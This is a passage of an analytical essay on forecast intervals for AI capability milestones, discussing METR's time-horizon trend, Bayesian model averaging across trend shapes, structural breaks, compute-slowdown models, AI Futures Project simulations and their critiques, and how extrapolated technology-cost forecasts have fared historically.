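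Measuring the milestone will also be difficult. The longest tasks in the 2025 suite take people about 30 hours, less than a fifth of the one-month threshold. Since May 2026, METR's measurements page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their update. Confirming a one-month horizon would require much longer tasks, and Kwa notes that most months-long work involves collaboration, which none of METR's tasks do. Different reasonable choices of longer tasks could produce quite different trends, so even the condition that "the trend continues" becomes less definite as the threshold gets closer.

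METR's researchers left a credible interval for the overall forecast to future work, but when they announced the paper, they said they were fairly confident that horizons were growing by about one to four doublings a year. The bootstrap interval for the doubling time corresponds to a narrower range of 1.5 to 2.2 doublings a year. Starting from o3 in April 2025, horizons would reach one month in late 2026 at four doublings a year, and in late 2031 at one. This range of about five years rests on judgement and has no stated probability, but it could have been included in the same sentence as the two-year interval.

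## The case for an interval that includes other trend shapes and breaks

Most people who look up a milestone date want to know when the event will happen, whatever the trend does in the meantime. A conditional interval doesn't answer that question. The forecaster needs a *predictive distribution*, which divides 100% of the probability among all possible arrival dates and "never". It accounts for every trend shape the forecaster considers possible and every break (a sudden change in the trend) that could come before the milestone. An 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile of that distribution to the 90th.

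An interval that includes other trend shapes and breaks requires a probability for each, and a forecaster can estimate only some of these from the data. Someone has to judge the rest, and a forecaster who has studied the trend for months is better placed to do so than a reader who has seen one chart.

### How model averaging works

The standard way to combine several trend shapes is *Bayesian model averaging*. The forecaster lists the candidate shapes, gives each a prior probability, and updates these probabilities on the data. The update uses each shape's *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the observed results under that shape, averaged over the slopes and other settings its prior allows. An extra parameter lets a curve pass closer to the points, but it also spreads the curve's probability over many results that never occurred. A flexible curve therefore gains probability only if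 it fits much better than a simple one.

The weight of shape M_k is

w_k = P(M_k) × P(data | M_k) / Σ_j [ P(M_j) × P(data | M_j) ]

If a forecaster initially considers an exponential and a faster-than-exponential curve equally likely, and the data are three times as probable under the second, the weights become 25% and 75%. To pool the two forecasts, a computer picks a shape at random according to the weights, picks settings for that shape that are consistent with the data, and records when the curve crosses the threshold. It repeats this thousands of times, and the recorded dates form the predictive distribution.

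Its variance has two parts:

Var(date) = Σ w_k σ_k² + Σ w_k (μ_k − μ)²

Here μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of the date under shape k, and μ is the pooled mean. The first sum is the average uncertainty within each shape, and the second is the disagreement between shapes. A forecaster who picks one shape sets the second sum to zero, even if other shapes fit almost as well. In Draper's oil-price forecasts, which Chatfield describes, that would have removed about 80% of the variance. Picking the shape that best fits the data also makes the interval too narrow because the usual formulas assume the forecaster chose it before seeing the data.

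### Four curves through METR's data

Jonas Moss's Bayesian reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, contains most of what a forecaster needs for such an average. Moss used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and exam questions' difficulty together. Here, the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. A task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time it takes a human, plus a random amount, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard.

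Moss then tried four trends in ability over release date. A linear trend in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. A quadratic trend speeds up, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve approaches a ceiling. All four fit the results up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about equally well but give different milestone dates. Besides the one-month horizon, Moss used a threshold of 125 years, which is one guess at the horizon an AI would need to take over all the coding at an AI company.

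| Trend in ability | One-month horizon, 95% credible interval | 125-year horizon, 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | March 2028 to May 2029 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | March 2027 to October 2028 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | May 2027 to January 2029 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | Almost never crosses | Almost never crosses |

The average date for the one-month milestone is September 2028 with a linear trend, November 2027 with a quadratic trend and January 2028 with a power law, a spread of ten months. For the 125-year milestone, the spread is more than two and a half years.

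Moss didn't publish a pooled interval, but a rough one can be calculated from the table. With equal weights on the first three shapes, the 95% range for the one-month horizon runs from about spring 2027 to early 2029, nearly two years, compared with 14 months for the linear trend alone. The range for the 125-year horizon runs from late 2028 to mid-2033, twice as wide as the linear one. Differences between the shapes' estimates account for about half of the pooled variance at one month and about three-fifths at 125 years, so the choice of shape matters more for later milestones.

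Giving the saturating curve a quarter of the weight moves the median date for reaching a one-month horizon only from about March to about June 2028. But it also puts nearly a quarter of the probability on never reaching that horizon, so the 95% interval has no upper end.

The weights are the weak point. "Your priors rule here", Moss writes. He compared the four shapes by how well each predicted results left out of the fit, and the scores differed by at most about six points on a logarithmic scale, which he counts as a tie. But converting those scores directly into weights could give one shape nearly all the weight, because a six-point difference is a ratio of about 400 to 1. The scores have standard errors, so that ratio is uncertain, but a forecaster who uses a formula to set the weights still needs to check how it treats small differences.

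A longer record didn't settle which trend shape fits best either. In the comments on Moss's post, a METR researcher noted that METR has data going back to 2019 and guessed that a straight line and a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole period best. Moss refitted all four shapes to the longer record. Their scores were even closer, within about three points, but the older models produced a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. He didn't try a line with a break in it. In one curve he tried, ability becomes infinite at some date, but the estimate of that date barely moved from the prior, so the data provided almost no information about it.

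Moss's warning about treating the human times as exact applies to every row of the table, so all of these intervals are too narrow, and pooling the rows does not fix that.

### Errors of level and errors of slope

Some of the disputes about METR's measurements matter much less for a milestone date than they seem to. If every horizon is too high by the same factor x, the line has the wrong level, and the date moves by

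doubling time × log₂ x

Unlike the effect of an error in the slope, this delay doesn't grow with the distance to the threshold.

In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR tested how much the estimated time horizon depends on the curve that links success to task length. AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. The standard logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so fitting them flattens the curve, which can push the 50% point out to longer tasks. METR showed this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this only improved the model's record, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

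METR then tried 11 other ways of fitting the data, including curves that tolerate odd failures and methods that assume no particular formula. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5, or 0.58 doublings, across the reasonable choices. At 131 days per doubling, close to the 4.3 months that Moss found, that difference shifts a milestone date by 77 days.

Larger corrections are possible. To estimate the effect of errors in the human times, METR added extra noise to them, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. On the standard curve, this lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to seven hours 38 minutes, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain. The note's lowest figure, five hours nine minutes, combines the noise correction with a different curve and the removal of all public tasks. Even that is only 1.2 doublings below the published value, or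 a little over five months of progress.

These calculations assume that the same error affects every model, but some errors affect only some models. METR found that noise in the human times had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. An error that inflates only the newest models' horizons also makes the trend line too steep. If the last model's horizon in a two-year record is too high by a factor of 1.5 and the first model's is correct, the true doubling time is about 146 days instead of 131. When the last model appears to have a 12-hour horizon, the projected date of a one-month horizon then moves by nearly five months, compared with two and a half if the error affected every model equally.

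In his other main finding, which is also about level, Moss argues that METR's horizons at an 80% success rate are about ten times too long, because difficult tasks lower the success rate at a given length more than easy ones raise it. A statistician who works with METR built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, so the two analyses disagree by more than a factor of ten. If growth is exponential, a factor of ten shifts milestone dates by about 14 months. Moss says the effect on timelines is at most about a year, but in his own results the linear trend reaches a one-month horizon at 80% success in February 2029 for a task of average difficulty and in October 2030, 20 months later, for a random task.

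Nguyen and Fithian raise a harder problem with the vertical axis itself. A time horizon converts an AI's ability into human time, and they found that difficulty is flat for tasks between two and 30 minutes, so the conversion isn't uniform. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially so far. But difficulty could also be flat or steep beyond the longest current tasks, which end roughly 2.5 doublings short of the 167-hour threshold. If it were completely flat over that stretch, the milestone would arrive about 11 months early at 131 days per doubling. If it were steep, the delay would have no obvious limit. A forecaster who averages only over curves of ability against time will miss this uncertainty, which lies in how ability translates into hours.

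One of Nguyen and Fithian's results partly supports METR's line. When they plotted their estimates of ability directly, without converting them to human time, the points matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly after rescaling. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where its labels in hours are wrong. That is useful for judging how fast AI is improving, but a milestone date depends on the labels.

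### Forecasting breaks that haven't happened

Averaging over smooth curves still assumes that one of them will last until the milestone. Economists often can't assume that, because most economic series break. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) sets out a way to include future breaks in a forecast.

Their method divides the past into regimes, each with its own growth rate and amount of noise. In every period the series either stays in its current regime, with probability p, or moves to a new one. The chance that it stays for exactly j more periods and then breaks is therefore

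p^j × (1 − p)

If no break comes before the target date, the forecast uses the current regime's settings. If one does, the model draws the new regime's settings from a distribution estimated from all the past regimes. The forecast widens only a little if past regimes were similar, because the new one will probably resemble them, and it widens more if they differed a lot. The final forecast averages over every possible number and timing of future breaks, weighted by probability. Pesaran and colleagues also average over the number of past breaks, which is also uncertain.

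This method forecast US Treasury bill rates better than methods that ignore breaks, especially at long horizons. It could learn from several regimes in the long history of those rates, but METR's record starts in 2019 and has perhaps one break, around 2024.

One break is little evidence of how often breaks occur. Suppose a forecaster starts by treating every yearly probability of a break from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, then sees one break in seven years. The best estimate becomes 22% a year, but the 95% credible interval runs from about 3% to 53%. That interval implies a 9% to 89% chance of at least one break in the next three years. The size of the next break is even less certain, because two growth rates are too few to estimate a distribution.

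With so little history, a forecaster can look instead for a cause that would change the trend. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, do this for *compute*, the computing power that companies use to develop AI. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute as well. In the long run, algorithms then improve in proportion to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep their shares of the total, both sources of progress depend on the same quantity, and

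growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant that can be estimated from the past. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow at about the historical rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly after that. Whitfill and colleagues use this path and move the one-month milestone from 2029 to 2033. At an 80% success rate, the milestone comes seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining growth falls in the slow period.

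The evidence for the constant c is limited. Whitfill and colleagues checked it on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in training compute. Horizons rose with compute roughly as predicted over about four orders of magnitude, with some sign of levelling off at the top. When they allowed for that levelling off, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. Their model also rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more compute. A forecaster who considers that possible would have to include it as a separate scenario.

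The paper starts from the slower growth of 2019–2025, but the time horizon of the best models METR has measured now doubles every 3.6 months and is about two doublings short of one month. At that rate, it would pass one month in 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then affect the dates of later milestones, such as the full automation of coding.

### A simulation and a second opinion

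The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has gone furthest in trying to combine all of this in one forecast. Its blog post *Beyond The Last Horizon* describes its early method. The group started from METR's trend but asked experienced forecasters and subject experts for probability distributions instead of single numbers. One expert thought that a "superhuman coder" would need a horizon of about six weeks, with an 80% range from 16 hours to 4,000 hours, which alone spans eight doublings. The simulation also had a term for changes in the trend, which could speed up if AI began to automate research or slow down if the easy gains ran out.

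The forecasters used the same simulation but disagreed about the inputs, and their median dates ranged from October 2027 to January 2032.

A later version, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), forecasts an *automated coder*, an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. It relates time horizons to *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. The forecaster first guesses the time horizon an automated coder needs. The simulation then estimates how fast effective compute will grow, accounting for limits on chips, money and staff, and for AI systems that speed up research as they improve. Repeating this with many settings produces a distribution of dates.

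The setting that matters most is the *doubling difficulty growth factor*, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less effective compute than the one before. If effective compute grows steadily, the same factor applies to calendar time. When the first doubling takes a time d and each later one takes r times as long as the last, n doublings take

d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

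Going from a one-month horizon to 125 years of work takes about 10.6 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.3 months, all of them together take 3.8 years at a constant pace, 2.4 years if each doubling is 10% quicker than the last, and 6.2 years if each is 10% slower. Small differences in r compound, so changing r alone can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2050 in Kwa's example. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives the model's sensitivity to r as one reason for proposing an alternative with eight parameters instead of 33.

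Each of the AI Futures Project's forecasters also publishes an "all-things-considered" forecast, which adjusts the simulation's output for whatever the model leaves out. In December 2025, the simulation gave a median arrival date of late 2030 for the automated coder under Eli Lifland's settings. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His final 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085, more than 57 years.

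Lifland had some evidence that such adjustments help. He had made a similar one to the group's earlier model, moving its median for the superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and by December 2025 he thought the later date looked more accurate. Within months, though, new evidence favored earlier dates. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Shifts of more than a year would have been alarming if the interval were two years wide, but they are unsurprising when it spans decades.

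In its second update of 2026, the AI Futures Project relied less on time horizons because it had decided that nobody could say with confidence which horizon an automated coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. It added two other measures, the revenue of the leading AI company and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The model pools the three methods by model averaging, using weights that each forecaster sets by judgement.

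Uplift gets the most weight because its threshold is easier to define. In the group's simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. A threshold of 32 times would add only three and a half months. But today's uplift is much less certain than the threshold. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study, while an internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of four. With the other numbers unchanged, the automated coder is about 44 months away if uplift is now 1.04 and about 13 months away if it is four.

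All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the inputs for every method and all three use the same forecast of effective compute. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously leaned toward their existing views, and Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift settings. Pooling methods that share errors makes an interval too narrow.

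Another member of the team thought the pooled model was overconfident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubles the chance that an automated coder arrives after 2034.

Even these forecasts are conditional. The AI Futures Project had never been clear about whether it was predicting real dates or dates in a world where nothing deliberately slows AI down, and some of its forecasters had assumed the second. It now forecasts progress that is as fast as technically possible, so its interval, like METR's, doesn't account for government limits on AI development.

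### Who chooses the width

A critic can object that the forecaster mostly chooses the width of such an interval. If four shapes fit equally well and one break in seven years is little evidence about the next, the forecaster's weights determine the width. One careful forecaster could publish an interval of two years and another an interval of 50 years from the same data. Anyone can at least reproduce the width of a conditional interval.

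But every forecast has weights, because leaving out a shape gives it a weight of zero, which is usually harder to defend than a small one. Moss's dates for the one-month horizon show the effect of a weight above zero. The linear trend alone gives a 95% range that begins in March 2028. If the quadratic and the power law together get just 5% of the weight, the range begins in late 2027. At 20% it begins in mid-2027, and at two-thirds only a little earlier, in spring 2027. Any serious weight on these faster curves therefore gives roughly the same early end, so the exact weight matters little for that end of the range.

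The late end of the range, by contrast, is sensitive to small changes in the weight given to the saturating curve. Adding that curve to the linear trend with a weight of 2% moves the late end from May to about July 2029, and a weight of 3% leaves the range with no upper limit. No data could distinguish a 2% prior from a 3% one, so the critic is right that the upper limit of a 95% interval depends on a choice of weight. An 80% interval is less sensitive to that choice, because a curve that never reaches the milestone needs at least 10% of the weight to remove the upper limit. A forecaster can also avoid the problem by giving the probability that the milestone arrives by certain dates, as the AI Futures Project does for 2030 and 2035.

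If the forecast lists the dates under each trend shape along with the weights, a reader who disagrees can change the weights and pool the dates again, which keeps the main advantage of a conditional interval. The AI Futures Project has a website where visitors can change the settings and see new dates, and Whitfill and colleagues built one that converts any path of future compute into a path for the time horizon.

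Neither kind of adjustment can give weight to something nobody has thought of. Until its second update of 2026, the AI Futures Project's simulation let companies benefit from better software without first training a new model on it. Correcting this made very fast progress after the automated coder less likely. Reweighting the thousands of simulated futures in earlier versions could not have widened the forecast to allow for the training delay, because none of them included it.

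## The case that no calculated interval can carry the whole uncertainty

A forecaster can average over trend shapes and breaks only after thinking of them and giving each one a weight. Some critics of AI forecasts conclude that the largest doubts about a milestone date will always lie outside the calculation, where people have to judge them. Some of them publish very wide ranges based on judgement, and others decline to give dates.

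### Expert disagreement

In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay, the philosopher Toby Ord argues for wide date ranges for *transformative AI*. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He thinks there isn't enough evidence to pin down when it will arrive.

Ord first points out that well-informed people still disagree. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country full of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Both camps have shortened their forecasts as evidence came in but remain far apart. Ord argues that a forecaster with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that equally capable people see things more clearly,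 when they do about half the time.

A forecaster who gives Erdil's view a weight of one-fifth must put at least a 10% chance on dates after 2045, because half of Erdil's probability lies there. The forecaster's 80% interval therefore can't end before 2045.

Ord also points out that many experts' own distributions are already wide, even those of people known for expecting AI soon.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median | 80% interval |
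|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 |
| Estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023 | Transformative AI | Varies | At least 50 years wide in every case |
| Surveys of AI researchers, 2022 and 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Not stated | From years to centuries |
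| Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 | 3 to 100 years from now |

He describes the community forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, as very broad too. For planning, he divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% in all later terms. On these figures, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

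These ranges are much wider than METR's two-year range, partly because they are for much vaguer and more distant events than a one-month time horizon. Ord's argument doesn't show that METR's range should span decades.

Disagreement among experts is also an imperfect guide to how wrong they might be, because people who read the same evidence can make the same mistake. Ord himself reports that within five years, the average Metaculus forecast for artificial general intelligence fell from about 50 years away to about five. The spread of forecasts at the start of that period would have been a poor measure of how far the whole group was about to move.

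If every expert follows Ord's advice, pooling their forecasts also becomes harder, because each distribution would already include the other experts' opinions and an average would count them repeatedly. One researcher who replied to the essay publishes numbers close to a personal view for this reason. That researcher gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, and deferring to other experts would widen the range only a little.

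### A simulation built around a chosen curve

In June 2025, a pseudonymous computational physicist published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project had released this simulation in April to forecast when a *superhuman coder* would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

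The physicist's main objection was that the assumed shape of the trend largely determined those dates. Slightly under half of the simulated futures used a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The other inputs varied between runs, but the 10% was fixed, as was the starting horizon of 15 minutes (at an 80% success rate). If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for any number of doublings can never exceed

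4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve becomes infinite at that point wherever it starts. One of the forecasters assumed a threshold of ten years of human work. Starting from 15 minutes, the curve reaches that threshold in about 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times lower, it takes only eight months longer, whereas with a constant doubling time the extra doublings would take more than 13 years. When a reader ran the actual simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

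The same property hides disagreement about the threshold. Another forecaster thought a horizon of six weeks would be enough. On the accelerating curve, six weeks and ten years are less than eight months apart, but at a constant 4.5 months per doubling they are more than two years apart. (These figures leave out a further speed-up that the model added for AI's help with research.)

To show how little the data constrained the trend's shape, the physicist fitted two accelerating curves to METR's results, each with three adjustable numbers. They fitted almost equally well, but one became infinite by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months then. The physicist then drew six curves that someone could defend by choosing which data points to trust. These reached the forecasters' thresholds as early as 2026, as late as 2035, or never. The physicist endorsed none of them and did not consider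 them equally likely.

For the model's other method, the write-up showed a fitted curve predicting when AI would match the best human on a benchmark of research engineering tasks, with an 80% range of about a year, from early 2026 to early 2027. The simulation replaced the curve with dates that the forecasters chose by judgement. One forecaster's 80% range was 15 months, and the other's was more than five years.

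The spread of simulated dates therefore depended on the curves the forecasters chose, the odds they gave each curve, and their uncertainty about the inputs they allowed to vary. It couldn't show how likely the curves themselves were to be wrong.

Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland conceded several errors and paid the physicist $500. The most important was a bug in how the model calculated AI's effect on the speed of research, and fixing it delayed the median date by nine months. These changes, along with corrections from another critic and the group itself, moved the median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029 in the time-horizon method. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group also let the 10% vary between runs, dropped the benchmark step from its next model, and added a notice that the forecast relied substantially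 on intuitive judgement.

Kokotajlo and Lifland continued to defend the shape of the trend. They said they should have put more weight on accelerating growth, because an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Lifland also argued that very long tasks mostly require the same general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so progress on one long task should carry over to others. They replied to the 15-nanosecond test that a lower starting horizon should come with a slower first doubling, because the ease of each doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. Their defence of the curve is coherent, but they acknowledged that it rests on argument rather than data.

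The correction of more than two years supports the physicist's general point, since no amount of random sampling would have revealed a bug in the code. It doesn't follow that *AI 2027* was too aggressive. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts this several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.)

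METR's range for that speed-up ran from about 1.3 to 3 times, so progress that took a year at the old pace would take between four and nine months. The range also depends on how people read the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The range also covers only the current speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it will compound is again a question about the shape of the curve.

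### Whether the tasks represent real work

An interval that correctly predicts when AI will reach a one-month horizon on METR's tasks may still not show when AI can do a month of someone's job. In *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, Witkin argues that the tasks are so unlike real work that the graph shows almost nothing about when AI might replace workers.

Much of Witkin's evidence comes from METR's own paper. A computer scores every task, and no task involves working or competing with others. Resources are rarely tight, a single mistake is rarely fatal, and little changes unless the AI changes it. METR's researchers rated the tasks that take people at least a minute on 16 such factors, which they called "messiness". None of the models they tested succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

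Those models date from early 2025 or before, and Kwa and colleagues found that success on messy tasks was rising about as fast as on tidy ones. That suggests models will eventually do real work, but later than they do the benchmark tasks. The length of that lag is also uncertain, and METR's interval doesn't include this uncertainty. If the benchmark date has a two-year range and the lag could be anywhere from zero to four years, the date for real work has a six-year range, mostly because of the lag.

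Witkin also criticizes METR's measurements of how long tasks take people. METR recruited participants mainly through its staff's professional networks, and the 97 tasks that provide most of the graph's longer times had about three successful attempts each. METR paid participants by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, although it also paid bonuses for speed. In a separate comparison, engineers who maintained METR's own code fixed problems in it 5 to 18 times faster than METR's contractors.

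If every human task time were too long by a factor of 5 to 18, the trend line would be 2.3 to 4.2 doublings too high. At METR's original 207 days per doubling, a milestone would come 16 to 28 months later than forecast. Witkin suspects that the longest tasks are the most inflated, which would also make the line too steep. If only the top of the line were too high by these factors, the true doubling time would be roughly 260 to 320 days, outside METR's 95% interval of 166 to 240. The factors come from a small comparison on one organisation's code, so these results are closer to a worst case than to an estimate.

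Random error in the human times matters much less. Witkin expected proper intervals for those times to be enormous, and Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks in its later suite. Yet when ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in the human times in the horizon calculations, the horizons' confidence intervals became only 14% wider. Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but a bias shared by most of the people METR hired would not.

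METR accepts much of this, and warns on its measurements page that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs, because the tasks suit a newcomer with little background knowledge and are "cleaner" than most paid work. AI performance also falls substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it with automatic tests.

In its January 2026 note, METR adds that AI companies can train their models on anything a computer can grade. A benchmark of gradable tasks will therefore tend to overstate real-world performance unless its tasks are more realistic than the companies' own training tasks. Some work is also worth automating only if models succeed at least 98% of the time, but measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of task length, more than the 228 in METR's whole suite. METR also describes a puzzling OpenAI finding that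 the price of freelance software jobs, a rough guide to how long they take, did not predict whether a model would succeed at them.

Witkin's conclusion that the graph is beyond saving still goes too far. One reader replied that critics should predict how far the trend will fail to carry over, so that METR or others could test the prediction. Some sceptics had done this in 2025, predicting that exponential growth would not extend beyond software. METR later studied other fields and found similar growth at different levels.

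In its November 2026 update, METR tested the objection more directly by including tasks that require judgement. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. An interval fitted to that trend can't show when models will catch up with people on tasks that require judgement.

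### Scoring a judged range

A range based on judgement can include all these doubts, but its width is hard to justify, and a forecaster who fears being wrong can always choose a wider one. Ord's argument supports a broad distribution, but it is not enough to justify putting 80% of it between 3 and 100 years from now rather than between 5 and 60.

Scoring rules can discourage very wide intervals. A common rule for an 80% interval adds its width to ten times the size of any miss, and lower scores are better. Ord's interval is 97 years wide, so it scores 97 if transformative AI arrives within it. A two-year interval would have to miss by nine and a half years to score as badly. But the score can't be calculated until transformative AI arrives. Ord's interval misses at the early end if that happens before 2029, but nobody could record a miss at the late end until the 2120s.

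People also have to be able to agree on whether the milestone has happened. One reader objected that people could argue for years about whether AI "could take over". Ord agreed that his thresholds were vague, but answered that a precise substitute would need another forecast to connect it to what matters. A forecast of when AI could do 99% of remote jobs, for example, might depend on whether the law reserves the last few for humans. METR's one-month horizon has the same drawback because, although it is easier to score than Ord's milestone, it is further from the event most people care about.

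Judgement can also produce ranges that are too narrow. Fixing the speed-up at exactly 10% per doubling was a judgement, and Cotra's January 2026 forecast of time horizons proved too conservative within two months.

### Inside the calculation or beside it

Ord suggests that averaging three experts' probability distributions is a reasonable approach. This is a form of pooled modelling that combines people's forecasts instead of curves. He and the forecasters who build simulations agree that some of the weights have to come from judgement. They disagree about whether the weight on possibilities that no model describes should be included in the calculation or reported separately.

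Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a probability ε that the model is wrong in some way nobody has specified. If the model gives a probability F that the milestone arrives by a certain date, the overall probability lies between

(1 − ε) × F and (1 − ε) × F + ε

The lower value applies if all the unspecified futures are slow, and the higher one if they are all fast. With F at 70% and ε at 20%, the answer is between 56% and 76%.

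If ε, the probability of futures outside the model, is small, it changes an 80% interval little. When ε is 5%, the early end lies between the model's 5th and 11th percentiles, and the late end between its 89th and 95th. Once ε reaches 10%, the model can't limit how early the interval starts or how late it ends, because the futures outside it could account for all the probability in either tail. The claim that no calculated interval can carry the whole uncertainty is therefore true of an 80% interval if the forecaster gives such futures at least a 10% chance and can't say when the milestone would arrive in them.

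Forecasters can often say something about the timing. The AI Futures Project member who thought the pooled model was overconfident effectively moved about an eighth of its probability to dates after 2035. The result is a complete distribution, which planners need, but a reader who sees only the final curve can't tell that the shift came from judgement. Publishing the model's output alongside the adjusted forecast, as Lifland does, avoids this problem.

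The physicist preferred to do without such numbers and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that this advice still depends on probabilities. Someone very uncertain about when advanced AI will arrive could spread the probability evenly over the next thousand years or give some weight to AI companies' forecasts that it will arrive soon, and these two views lead to different plans. In his example, someone deciding whether to spend years at law school has to act on some view of the odds, even if they never write it down.

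A forecaster can include a doubt in the calculation once someone finds a way to measure it. If METR can establish how quickly models improve at tasks that require judgement, a forecaster could estimate how far models lag on those tasks compared with checkable ones and include that lag in the milestone date. There is no such data on the chance of an undiscovered bug in the simulation, so a forecaster can only state it beside the result.

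## How intervals on extrapolated trends have held up outside AI

Trend forecasts for AI are too recent to show how often their intervals contain the actual outcome. Researchers in other fields have decades of forecast records, which they have used to measure *coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals of a given nominal level. Over many forecasts, 95% intervals of the right width contain about 95% of outcomes.

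### Hindcasts of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond ran a test that closely resembles an AI trend forecast. They collected yearly costs, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, for 66 technologies including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

They then made *hindcasts*, which are forecasts of past years that use only earlier data. They calculated the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost over six consecutive years, extrapolated it from the last of those years, and compared the result with every later year on record. Starting from every possible year gives 8,212 hindcasts, of which they used the 6,391 that extended no more than 20 years ahead. Some costs are much more volatile than others, so to pool the errors from all 53 technologies, they divided each error by the standard deviation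 of that technology's five yearly changes before the forecast.

The random-walk formula from the ten-model example predicts how large these pooled errors should be. For a forecast τ years ahead, the average squared error should be

2 × (τ + τ²/5)

The factor of 2 is there because five changes give only a rough estimate of volatility. The formula gives 2.4 at one year, 60 at ten years and 200 at 20 years. The typical error is the square root of these values, so it should grow about ninefold between the first year and the twentieth.

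The real errors grew at close to this rate, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The formula's intervals would need to be about 1.4 times as wide. Without that correction, nominal 95% intervals would contain about 88% of outcomes.

Farmer and Lafond could close the gap by assuming that shocks partly carry over, so that a technology that beats its trend one year tends to beat it again the next. If 63% of each year's shock recurs the following year, the formula matches the errors to within sampling error at all 20 horizons. They chose 63% to fit these same errors, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be, although a single number fits every horizon. Estimates from the individual cost series average only about 25%. The higher figure may be compensating for something else the formula leaves out, such as lasting changes in growth rates.

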